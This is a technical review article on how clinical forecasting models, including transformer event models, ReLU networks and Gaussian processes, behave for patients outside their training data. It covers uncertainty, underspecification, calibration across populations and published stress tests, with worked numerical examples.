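# Clinical forecasts for patients unlike the training data: hidden extrapolation, how to detect it, and whether doing so reduces harm

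## Clinical forecasts and the limits of their training data

A trajectory model uses a patient's record to date to forecast later measurements, events or risks, such as blood pressure in six hours, the onset of sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection), kidney injury or death before discharge. The record is a series of dated entries, mostly diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results and vital signs. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The fitted model then returns a forecast for any new record in the right format, and the forecast looks the same whether the past patients included thousands like the new one or none.

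*From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies, dates the first phase of clinical forecasting with deep learning to 2016–2018, when researchers were still asking whether routine records could support such forecasts at all. They can, and researchers have since moved on to harder uses, such as forecasting how a patient's course would change under a different treatment.

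In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on the records of 127,332 patients of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model learned to predict each entry in a record from the entries before it. Twenty-four hours after a patient enters intensive care, it generates 50 possible continuations of that patient's record. The predicted risk of an event is the share of continuations in which it happens, excluding any that end too early to tell. For example, if blood pressure falls dangerously low within a day in 15 of the 50, the risk is 30%. Over 19 outcomes, the model matched the best of 144 conventional configurations, with a mean AUROC of 0.836 against 0.834. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who had the event above one who did not. The test patients came from the same health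 system as the training patients, and Lyu and colleagues have not yet tested the model on another one.

When none of the 50 futures settles whether an event occurs, the software still reports a number. It uses the event's overall frequency in the training data, which contains nothing about the patient. For death in hospital, this happened in only 3 of 8,947 validation stays. For unusual patients, the way the software encodes a record matters more than this fallback. It groups most codes found in fewer than 0.5% of training patients into broader categories, and it replaces each laboratory value with its decile, the tenth of the training values into which it falls. The top tenth has no upper limit, so a high value in that range and the most extreme one ever measured enter the model as the same symbol.

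### What a risk of 30% leaves open

Most clinical models give only a point prediction, a single value or risk with no indication of its uncertainty, as Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. They compare two tools for traumatic brain injury, CRASH and IMPACT. CRASH gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT gives its risks without an interval.

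A predictive distribution gives a probability to each possible outcome. The 50 futures in TWICE are draws from such a distribution. For an event that either happens or does not, the distribution is just the risk, such as 30% for and 70% against. The 30% expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of how firmly the data support 30% rather than 10% or 60%.

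Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and unmeasured causes. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that two patients with the same values in the best possible model may still have different outcomes, and that data from more patients like them would not change this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, so more patients of the same kind would reduce it. According to *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, high aleatoric uncertainty marks an ambiguous case that needs further evaluation, while high epistemic uncertainty is a reason for the model to give no forecast.

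The training support is the region of patient records where the training data contain enough cases to determine a forecast. A patient whose record falls outside this region is an out-of-support patient, called "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in the machine-learning literature. The boundary is gradual because cases become sparser near it, and Riley and colleagues expect risk estimates to be more uncertain for people with less common combinations of values.

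A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event. Because calibration describes groups, a model can be well calibrated over 10,000 patients and badly wrong about the ten who resemble none of the others, since ten patients hardly move the average. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards does not help with this. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such recalibration gives a decision maker no information about epistemic uncertainty.

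### Two models that agree on every test patient

Lactate, a product of metabolism, rises in the blood when tissues are under stress. Suppose a developer trains two models to forecast death in hospital from lactate alone, using data in which every patient has a lactate between 1 and 4 mmol/L. Both models express risk as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the risk to one minus the risk. A log-odds of z corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^−z), so zero means 50%.

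In model A, the log-odds equal the lactate minus 4. Model B uses the same rule up to a lactate of 4, and its log-odds stay constant above that.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 50% |

The developer tests both models on patients she held out at random from the same data, so their lactates also lie between 1 and 4. Both models give each of these patients the same risk, so their AUROC, calibration and any other performance score are identical. Testing on a million more patients from the same source would not distinguish the models either. For a new patient with a lactate of 10, model A predicts a risk of 99.8% and model B predicts 50%, and neither output shows that the training data stopped at 4.

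Patients like this appear in *Hyperlactatemia and altered lactate kinetics are associated with excess mortality in sepsis* (Rezar, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2022), which examined 10,724 patients with sepsis in American intensive care units. Lactate reached 10 or more on the first day in 460 of them, and 362 of those (79%) died in hospital. Model A would have forecast about one survivor among the 460, and Model B would have forecast 230. In fact, 98 survived. The comparison is rough because both models are invented and neither was fitted to sepsis deaths, but it shows that both extrapolations can be wrong. Rezar and colleagues suggest that such lactate values, together with clinical findings, could help doctors decide when to limit treatment, and a doctor who reads a 99.8% risk of death may do so sooner than one who reads 50%.

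### Two meanings of under-specification

Writers on this subject use "under-specification" for two different faults. In the first, a forecast omits some or all of its uncertainty, especially the epistemic part. This is more plainly called unstated uncertainty. The second, underspecification proper, is a property of a training procedure, which can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

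Developers usually train a model by searching a class of models for one with a small average error on the training data, then check that its average error is also small on held-out data of the same kind. If many models in the class would pass this check, the procedure does not favor those that behave sensibly on other data, and an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed that starts the numerical search, determines which model it produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem as underspecification and reports it in systems for images, language and medicine, including one that forecasts kidney injury from hospital records.

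The simplest demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In the standard textbook model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is ten days, or if β is 0.7 and D is two days. Yet in the model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues obtained fits whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of D. They had generated the data from the same model they were fitting, so a wrong model cannot explain the failure.

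Either fault can be fairly harmless on its own, but the combination is dangerous. A developer who knows that models A and B fit equally well can report "50% to 99.8%" for a lactate of 10, and the doctor learns that the data do not determine the forecast. At a lactate of 2, the data include thousands of similar patients, so leaving out a narrow interval around 11.9% does little harm. But when a doctor sees only a single number for a lactate of 10, they can't tell that it was determined by a modelling choice with no support in the data.

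Adding an interval does not automatically fix this. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) locates epistemic uncertainty where admissible models disagree, and illustrates how much the result depends on which models are admissible. In its example, if only straight-line classifiers qualify, a point with no data near it can still receive a confident label. Similarly, suppose a large dataset pins the slope of model A to between 0.9 and 1.1, with the risk at a lactate of 2.5 held fixed. The interval at a lactate of 10 then runs from 99.5% to 99.9%. This looks reassuring, but the interval excludes model B only because the calculation included no curves that flatten.

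Barreñada and colleagues measured how much uncertainty such intervals can leave out. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When they varied only the sample of 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average. When they also varied the type of model, the handling of variables and missing values, and the hospital that supplied the data, the span grew to 39 points. Larger samples barely narrowed it, because adding patients does not settle choices such as how to define a tumour's size or which hospital's data to use. The mean AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so some of the spread must come from the weaker ones. The estimates varied this much even though the 100 patients came from the hospital that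 supplied much of the data, not from an unfamiliar population.

### Ordinary values in new combinations

With a single variable, the edges of the support are the lowest and highest values in the training data. A hospital record has hundreds of variables, and a patient can lie outside the support even if each value is common on its own in the training data. In *Severe hyperlactatemia in unselected surgical patients*, mortality in intensive care was 89% when sepsis had caused the high lactate and 50% when a seizure had. A training set could contain many patients with high lactate, all from sepsis, and many with seizures, all with low lactate. A patient with a seizure and a high lactate would then pass every check on single variables, even though the training set contained no one with both.

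As more facts about each patient are included, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any hospital's list of patients. Seventeen yes-or-no facts give 131,072 combinations, more than the number of patients on whom Lyu and colleagues trained their model, TWICE. In *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021) call the regions without patient data "blind spots". They illustrate the problem with two classifiers of cognitive impairment that do about equally well on the available patients but give opposite labels to most of a blind spot. This is the same problem as in the lactate example, but with two variables. In *Precision medicine and the cursed dimensions*, Barbour (2019) describes the same effect from the patient's side, noting that fewer people are close to average on many measurements at once than on any one of them. If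 95% of people fall in the normal range on each of 20 independent tests, only 36% do so on all 20.

Very large datasets do not remove the problem. *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network* (Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) compared the sequences of drugs that patients received for three common diseases. The data covered 250 million patients in four countries, according to Stanford Bio-X, a research institute at a participating university. About 10% of the patients with diabetes or depression, and almost 25% of those with high blood pressure, had a sequence that nobody else in the cohort shared.

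However, a patient with a unique record can still be supported by the training data. A model can learn from patients who differ only in ways that do not matter for the outcome, and Berisha and colleagues note that some blind spots are empty because no such patients exist. The obvious definitions of support do not separate these cases from the dangerous ones. A geometric definition counts a patient as supported if the record lies inside the convex hull of the training data, meaning that some weighted average of training records reproduces it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that with more than about 100 variables, new samples almost never fall inside the hull, even when they come from the same source as the training data. This definition would therefore classify nearly every patient as unsupported, including the great majority for whom the forecasts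 work well.

Distance to the nearest training patient seems more practical, but it requires a measure of how different two patients are. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the obstacles. Records mix categories with numbers, cover different lengths of time, and contain different tests at different intervals, and one odd heart rate matters less than an unexpected drug. The study also tested how well two methods recognise altered intensive-care records. It replaced some entries with random numbers, or with real entries from other patients so that each value was plausible and only the combination was new. The alarm was set to flag 30% of unaltered test patients. An ensemble of eight networks, which treats disagreement among its members as a warning, missed 1.6% of the records with random numbers and 33.7% of those with swapped entries. A network that also estimates distance from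 the training data missed under 0.7% and 22.3%. Both methods missed far more of the records with swapped entries, and this gap is more informative than the miss rates themselves, which may not carry over to real patients because some swaps changed almost nothing and others produced patients who could not exist.

Whether the training data support a forecast also depends on how patients' care was recorded, because records reflect what clinicians chose to measure as well as what happened in the body. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients' futures, warns that a recorded future is not purely biological. If a hospital starts to measure lactate every two hours instead of twice a day, its records change even though its patients have not.

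### The decisions in order

*Before the Clinic* recommends measuring the uncertainty, then identifying its source, defining how the system should respond, and validating all of this before clinical use. Anyone who must build or approve a trajectory model first needs to learn how it behaves outside its training data. The developer of model A could find out in a minute by entering a lactate of 10. The next step is to find out how many other models would have fitted the data equally well, and how much their forecasts for the same patient differ. Calibration comes after that, using patients from the hospital that intends to use the model.

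Clinical forecasts need a rule for flagging unfamiliar patients, which means choosing a measure of unfamiliarity and a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the forecasts will guide treatment, the rule has to cover treatments too. Feng and colleagues state the condition for comparing treatments, known as overlap, which requires that patients with a given history have sometimes received each treatment. If every patient with a creatinine above 3.0 goes on dialysis, the records contain no outcomes for such patients without it.

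Someone must also decide what a clinician sees when the rule flags a patient. The screen could show the number with a warning, a range, or no forecast. The sepsis system COMPOSER gives no forecast for patients too unlike its training data. The last decision is whether to keep using the system, which requires comparing how patients fare with and without it.

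## How different trajectory models extrapolate

A developer can test her model on a record with a lactate of 10, but she cannot test every unusual record. However, the way a model computes its output often determines how it behaves far from its training data. In the lactate example, model A's predicted risk kept rising beyond the highest lactate in the training data, while model B's stayed flat. Real trajectory models show both behaviors, and the uncertainty intervals that some of them produce are also extrapolated.

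### Networks with a single output

Many neural networks consist of layers of units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the inputs. Both models in the lactate example are ReLU networks. Model B's log-odds are (lactate − 4) − max(0, lactate − 4), and the second term cancels the first when lactate is above 4.

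*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier approaches complete certainty as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Suppose a patient's record is a list of numbers, each measured from the training average, and the whole list is multiplied by a growing factor α. The network divides the possible records into finitely many regions and computes its scores with a single linear formula in each. Beyond some α, the record stays in one region, where the score for each outcome changes by a fixed amount per unit of α. The gap between the highest score and the others therefore grows without limit, and the probability of the top-scoring outcome approaches 1. If the gap between the scores of two outcomes is 2α, the more likely one gets a probability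 of 88% at α = 1, 98% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 5.

The mild condition is that no two outcomes have exactly the same slopes in that last region. Model B violates it because its log-odds have a slope of zero above 4. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, so model A's pattern is the expected one. The theorem does not determine which outcome the model will favor, because that depends on the slopes in the outermost region. Few or no training patients may have reached that region, so a patient with highly unusual results could get a near-certain forecast of either death or survival.

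Adjusting the output after training does not fix this. Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, divides all scores by a constant, so a gap between scores that grows without limit will still do so. Withholding low-confidence forecasts also fails, because these forecasts are among the most confident the network makes. Hein and colleagues therefore added noise images to the training data of image classifiers and penalised any confident answer to them, which lowered confidence on noise and also on unrelated image collections. Hospital records have no equally obvious counterpart to noise images, because the patients who matter most have plausible values in new combinations.

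The theorem also has limits in medicine. It describes what happens as inputs grow without bound, but lactate values are bounded, and the proof does not establish how confident a given network will be at a lactate of 10. It covers only records that move outwards along a straight line, which leaves out most unusual combinations of ordinary values. It is best read as a reason not to rely on the architecture for protection.

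Other classifiers behave differently. In a radial basis function classifier, each training patient contributes to the score, and the contribution shrinks as e^(−γd²), where d is the distance to the new patient and γ sets how fast the influence fades. Far from everyone, all contributions vanish and the outcomes get equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues show that each of K outcomes is within ε of its equal share once the nearest training patient is at least a distance d away, with

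d² = (1/γ) ln( w / ln(1 + Kε) )

Here w measures how much the fitted weights differ between outcomes. With two outcomes, γ = 1, w = 10 and ε = 0.05, the predicted risk is between 45% and 55% for anyone more than 2.16 units from the nearest training patient.

A predicted risk of 50% is better than 99.8%, but it would still mislead a doctor. If 5% of patients in a unit die, a 50% risk of death is ten times the average, so the doctor would think the patient was in danger, not that the model lacked relevant data. No value of a single risk estimate can show that relevant data is missing.

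### Networks that also output a variance

An obvious remedy is to have the network output a range. It then computes two numbers from a record x, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises the average over patients of

(y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ ln σ²(x)

where y is the measured outcome. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that a normal (Gaussian) distribution gives to y. A large variance makes errors cheaper through the first term and costs more through the second. For a group of similar patients whose average squared error is 4, the sum is smallest when the variance is also 4. The network therefore learns how widely outcomes scatter among similar training patients, which is mainly aleatoric uncertainty.

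The training loss is an average over training patients, so it does not constrain the predicted variance where there are none. The variance is a fitted function and extrapolates in the same uncontrolled way as the mean.

Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, use this loss in PROGRESS, a model that forecasts cognitive decline from proteins in the spinal fluid and a few facts such as age. It predicts the starting level, yearly rate and acceleration of a patient's decline on a dementia scale, each with a variance. The network computes the logarithm of the variance as a linear function of its last hidden layer. If this logarithm fell by 1 for each standard deviation in some protein beyond the edge of the data, the interval four standard deviations out would be 14% as wide as at the edge. If the logarithm rose at the same rate, the interval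 would be 7.4 times as wide. Both versions would fit the training data equally well.

Moayedikia and colleagues write that patients with unusual profiles receive wider intervals, but they did not check this on patients unlike those in the training data. In the 294 test patients, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 98.0% of starting levels, 94.6% of rates and 98.3% of accelerations. These patients came from the same research centres as the training patients, and a method that gave everyone an interval of the same width could have achieved the same coverage.

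The closest thing to a test on unfamiliar patients was leaving out one of eight centres at a time, and coverage stayed near 95%. But an earlier processing step had adjusted the measurements to remove differences between centres, which makes a new centre look more familiar. Coverage for the starting level also stayed close to 95% across groups defined by sex, age and education (93.8% to 96.1%). None of these results shows whether intervals are wider for more unusual patients. The discussion states that older patients get wider intervals, but gives no widths by age. A proper test would rank patients by their distance from the training data, then report interval width and coverage for the most distant ones.

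PROGRESS gives the example of a doctor telling a patient to expect a decline of 0.5 points a year, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8. The intervals reported for the test patients were much wider, averaging 2.98 points for the yearly rate. Centred on 0.5, an interval of that width runs from an improvement of about 1 point a year to a decline of about 2. Wide intervals are justified, since the forecasts explained only about 6% of the variation in rates, but the width mostly reflects how poorly a single spinal fluid sample predicts any patient's future. PROGRESS also reruns the network with random units switched off, a technique called dropout that is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but it does not report that part of the uncertainty separately.

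### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process computes its uncertainty from the location of the data instead of learning it as a separate output. It treats the unknown curve as random and starts from a kernel k(a, b), a function that states how closely the curve's values at a and b should vary together. After noisy measurements at n points, the variance that remains at a new point x* is

v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

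The first term is the variance before any measurement, and the second is how much the data reduce it. In the second term, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k* lists the kernel values between x* and each measured point, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. When x* is far from every measured point, k* is close to zero, so the data barely reduce the variance and it stays close to its starting value.

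In clinical use, it matters what x stands for. In models of vital signs, x is often time, and the process describes one patient's blood pressure from hour to hour. Suppose the starting standard deviation is 10 mmHg, the measurement noise is 3 mmHg, and the kernel fades over about six hours, with k(a, b) = 100 e^(−(a−b)²/72). The standard deviation is then 2.9 mmHg immediately after a single measurement, 8.1 mmHg six hours later, and 9.9 mmHg after twelve hours, almost back to its starting value.

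The formula uses only the times of the measurements, not the measured pressures or anything else about the patient. Someone recovering from a routine appendectomy and someone with a combination of diseases absent from the training data get intervals of the same width if nurses took their measurements at the same hours. The interval widens with time since the last measurement because the process measures distance from the data only in time. It stops widening at 10 mmHg, a limit that developers usually estimate from the training patients and that may be far too small for a patient unlike them.

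If x is the patient's whole record, the variance grows with unfamiliarity. But the kernel must then measure how alike two patients are, which is hard for any distance between records. Fitting the kernel to data can make this worse. If creatinine hardly affected the outcome among the training patients, the fitted length scale for creatinine may be so long that all values count as close together, and an extreme value then barely widens the interval.

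### Simulated futures

TWICE, the Massachusetts model that generates 50 continuations of a record, is one of a growing number of generative event models. ETHOS was an early example. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) present another, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and forecasts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The Comet models from Epic, an American supplier of record systems, are the largest. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained them on data from 118 million patients.

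Where these models turn measurements into symbols, a single extreme value cannot drive the output towards certainty as it does in a ReLU network. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) replaces each measurement with its decile, as TWICE does, so the forecast is flat above the training range, like model B's. It takes the decile boundaries from one Boston hospital and applies them to two health systems in the Chicago area, so a value's symbol depends on where it ranks among the Boston measurements. Combinations and sequences of symbols can still be new to the model.

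If 20 of 100 simulated futures contain an event, the estimated risk is 20%. Another 100 futures would give a slightly different count, and the standard error of the estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. It falls to 1.3 points with 1,000 futures and 0.4 with 10,000. This error measures only how precisely the simulation estimates the model's own probability. If that probability is 20% for a patient whose real risk is 70%, simulating more futures brings the estimate closer to 20%.

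Sampling error still matters for rare events. Waxler and colleagues generated 60 futures per patient to forecast first diagnoses of diseases that each affected under 1.5% of patients. For a patient with a 1% risk, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 futures contains the disease. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) considers an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. Even for a patient at ten times the average risk, there is a more than 90% chance that none of 100 futures contains the outcome.

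Solo and colleagues propose two better estimators, SCOPE and REACH. Both use the probability that the model assigns to the event at every step, including steps where the event does not happen. SCOPE adds up these probabilities along each future until the event occurs or the future ends, then averages the sums over futures. REACH prevents the event from occurring while it generates a future, and records at each step the probability p that the event would otherwise have had. It then calculates the chance of at least one occurrence as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, and averages this over futures. For a three-step future with event probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5% in which the event does not occur, simple counting gives 0, SCOPE gives 8% and REACH gives 7.8%.

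SCOPE can produce a total above 100%, but it can use the same set of simulated futures for any number of outcomes. REACH needs some extra simulation for each outcome, and its variance is never larger than that of counting or SCOPE. In hospital data from Boston and Chicago, both methods came within 0.01 of the AUROC achieved by counting outcomes in 100 simulated futures, typically with 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer generated symbols. For two rare electrolyte disorders in the Boston data, the reduction was more than 80-fold.

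Solo and colleagues prove that both estimators are unbiased, meaning that on average they match the model's own probability. They do not claim that this probability is correct for the patient. For an out-of-support patient, REACH replaces a coarse, noisy estimate of the model's probability with a precise one, but that probability may be wrong.

### Calibration in other populations

The published tests mostly address easier questions than whether the model's probabilities hold in other populations. In UK Biobank, Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely matched the observed number of cases in five-year age brackets. They then applied the unchanged model to 1.93 million Danes and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. This is a good result for ranking patients, but it does not establish calibration, because halving every predicted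 risk for the Danes would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The absolute risks may well shift. UK Biobank recruited only living people, mostly aged 40 to 70, so its data contain no deaths before recruitment, and this gap affects the model's mortality estimates. A calibration check within the cohort cannot reveal the gap, because the forecasts and the outcomes both come from the same selected group. Shmatko and colleagues also warn that the model is unreliable after age 80, where follow-up is limited.

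The model also learned patterns created by how the British data were compiled. Some participants lack hospital records, so a hospital entry shows that this source is available for that person. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicts rates ten times higher on average in people who already have another hospital entry. Part of that increase may be genuine, but Shmatko and colleagues consider some of these associations artefacts. The Danish diagnoses came from a national register of hospital admissions, so a hospital entry there doesn't indicate which sources are available. A model that relies on this cue could rank Danes by risk reasonably well but still estimate the wrong risk for many of them.

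The calibration evidence for Comet covers the number of office visits, emergency visits and admissions in the following year. The predicted probabilities agreed well with the observed frequencies, but the test patients came from the same database as the training patients. Waxler and colleagues say they did not investigate calibration within subpopulations. Training on 118 million patients surely puts more people inside the support of the training data than training on a cohort of 400,000 does, but average calibration over so many patients is even less informative about a rare group.

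The best evidence that event models transfer between hospitals comes from Burkhart and colleagues. They used the model's internal summary of each record, rather than simulated futures, as the input to simple classifiers for 12 outcomes. When they moved these classifiers to another health system, the mean AUROC fell by 0.025, from 0.810 to 0.785. For LightGBM, a conventional method, it fell by 0.079. Patterns learned from event sequences thus seem to transfer to a new hospital better than counts of events do. However, both reported measures depend only on how the models rank patients, so calibration at the new hospital is still unknown.

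### Missing values filled with averages

Many models need a value for every variable, so software fills in missing values before the forecast, which is called imputation. The simplest method inserts the training average, which makes an unusual patient look typical. Suppose a patient's true lactate is 10, but nobody has measured it yet and the software inserts an average of 2. Model A then forecasts an 11.9% risk of death instead of 99.8%. Even an interval that accurately reflected the model's uncertainty at a lactate of 2 would be narrow, because that value is common.

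Filling in missing values with averages also makes unusual patients harder to detect. A patient who is four standard deviations from the average on each of five unrelated variables is 8.9 standard deviations away overall. If four of the five values are missing and the software replaces them with averages, the apparent distance is only 4 standard deviations.

More careful imputation reduces this problem but does not remove it. When one of the three proteins in PROGRESS is missing, the software estimates it from the other two, using the relationship found in patients with complete data. This preserves more information than filling in an average. But if a patient's proteins do not follow the usual relationship, the estimate replaces the missing value with one that fits it, which removes the feature that made the patient unusual.

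A model can also take a flag that marks each filled value, along with the time since the last real measurement. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (Nie, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this to forecast vital signs in intensive care. It carries the last measurement forward, or inserts a constant from the training data if the past 24 hours contain no measurement. Removing the flags and times changed the average error, about 0.38, by less than 0.00003. Five of the six vital signs were present in more than 89% of hours, so the flags could add little information. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about laboratory tests, which doctors order less frequently and often for a reason.

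### Forecasts fed back in as inputs

An event model simulates a patient's future one entry at a time. It adds each generated entry to the record it uses to generate the next, so small errors can accumulate. Suppose a patient's lactate really falls by 10% an hour but the model has learned 5%. If lactate starts at 10, the model predicts 9.5 after one hour instead of 9.0, an error few people would notice. After twelve hours, it predicts 5.4 instead of 2.8. The review *Medical world models* recommends that models of disease over time represent these compounding errors, because they can make long-range clinical forecasts unreliable.

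Feedback can also take an ordinary patient outside the training support, if the model generates combinations that do not occur in real records. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025), in *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*, trained two small models on patients with HIV and patients with acute low blood pressure, then had them continue the records. Each variable had a realistic distribution on its own, but the correlations between variables were often wrong. A generated record may therefore combine a plausible lactate and a plausible blood pressure that could not occur together in a real patient, and the model must then forecast from that record. Waxler and colleagues found that in futures generated by Comet, a far larger model, pairs of events occurred together about as often as in reality, so the failure is not inevitable.

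Simulated patients also drift towards the average. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to continue the histories of about 63,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, falling to under 14% twenty years later, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. Yet disease rates in the simulated population at ages 70 to 75 still matched reality. A simulation can therefore be right about the population after losing most of its information about the individual. This loss is probably faster for an unusual patient, since a model trained on ordinary patients tends to add ordinary entries, which soon make up much of the record.

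Some recent models avoid feeding their own predictions back in as input. The model in *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the length of the forecast as an input and computes the patient's state at that time without generating the events in between. PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN forecasts all six hours at once. These models still have to extrapolate when the starting record is unlike the training data.

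### A current forecaster and its smooth curves

PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN, a probabilistic forecaster from 2026, uses 24 hours of data to predict heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and two measures of blood pressure over the next six hours. It predicts a joint distribution over all 36 future values, so when one blood pressure falls in a simulated future, the other tends to fall too. The distribution is a Student-t, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. Nie and colleagues trained and tested the model on 6,882 patients from one hospital.

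The new model's average error was 0.377, in units of each variable's interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the training values). An older network, GRU-D, did marginally better at 0.376, but the new model's predicted distributions scored better than those of four probabilistic competitors. Its 50%, 80% and 95% intervals contained 53.3%, 83.1% and 95.8% of the later measurements, so they were slightly too wide on average. The width of these intervals is a learned output of the network, like the variance in PROGRESS, and nothing in the network's design makes the intervals widen for unfamiliar patients.

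The forecasts are weakest when a patient's condition changes suddenly. In a test case that Nie and colleagues chose in advance for its typical error, the central forecast followed stable stretches well but stayed close to the average when blood pressure changed abruptly, as one would expect from a single central curve. If a patient has an 80% chance of staying at a pressure of 80 mmHg and a 20% chance of falling to 50, the mean forecast is 74, which matches neither outcome. A Student-t distribution can widen to include both outcomes, but it cannot represent them separately because it has only one peak.

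Such failures barely change average coverage. Only about 1% of the test windows preceded the dataset's labeled adverse event, which resembles sepsis but lacks independent confirmation of infection. If the 95% intervals had missed every value in those windows, overall coverage would have dropped by about one percentage point. Nie and colleagues did find larger errors in the day before an event, about 0.395, compared with 0.376 in patients without one.

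Nie and colleagues also used the simulated vital signs to predict the event. The AUROC was 0.603, compared with 0.650 for a GRU-D classifier trained directly on the event and 0.640 for logistic regression. With alerts limited to 5% of windows, the simulated vital signs identified 10% of the windows that preceded an event, and logistic regression identified 20%. They conclude that the risk score is not accurate or calibrated enough for deployment, and that a system in clinical use should be able to withhold a forecast or call for human review when a patient is out of distribution.

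## Measuring disagreement between equally accurate models

A developer who suspects that many models would fit her data equally well can train some of them and compare their forecasts. D'Amour and colleagues define the set she is sampling from. A training procedure picks a model f from a class F, and the predictive risk of f on the training distribution P is its expected error,

R_P(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

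Here X is a patient's record, Y is the outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for forecasting f(X) when the outcome is Y. We can estimate this average on held-out patients from the same source. F* is the set of models that the procedure could return and whose predictive risk is close to the lowest achievable. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many models.

Retraining exposes only faults caused by underspecification, because those faults differ from one retrained network to the next. D'Amour and colleagues contrast them with structural failures, in which a bad rule works well on the training data. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink around the lesions doctors had judged cancerous. Ink predicts cancer in those images, so a hundred retrained networks could all rely on it and make the same mistake.

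### Fifteen models that forecast kidney injury

D'Amour and colleagues based their clinical test on a network that Tomašev and colleagues had built to forecast acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The network processes records in six-hour blocks and updates the predicted risk after each one. The data came from 703,782 patients treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2015. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, all recurrent networks, which process a record step by step and carry a running summary forward. They used five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit.

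On ordinary test data, the 15 versions had normalised precision-recall scores between 34.59 and 36.61. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of injuries that the alarms catch, across all alarm thresholds, and adjusts for how rare the injury is. A developer comparing the versions by this score would have little reason to prefer one to another.

The stress test concerned hospital routine. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad set of tests. Patients who need closer monitoring also have it measured at other hours, often with fewer other tests. Kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day, but the hour of a test and the tests that accompany it indicate how worried the staff are. A model can use this cue to make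 better predictions in any hospital with the same routine, but the cue may make its predictions worse elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues shifted every patient's record by a fixed number of hours, then also removed all blood tests except a standard panel of seven that includes creatinine. Neither change altered the creatinine values. The scores fell and spread further apart, most of all with both changes.

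One network was far more sensitive to the changes than another of the same type that differed only in its random seed. In both networks, the changes moved many predicted risks across the alarm threshold, so that a patient who would have triggered an alarm no longer did, or the reverse. The number of reversed decisions differed substantially between the two networks, and most reversals occurred for different patients or at different times.

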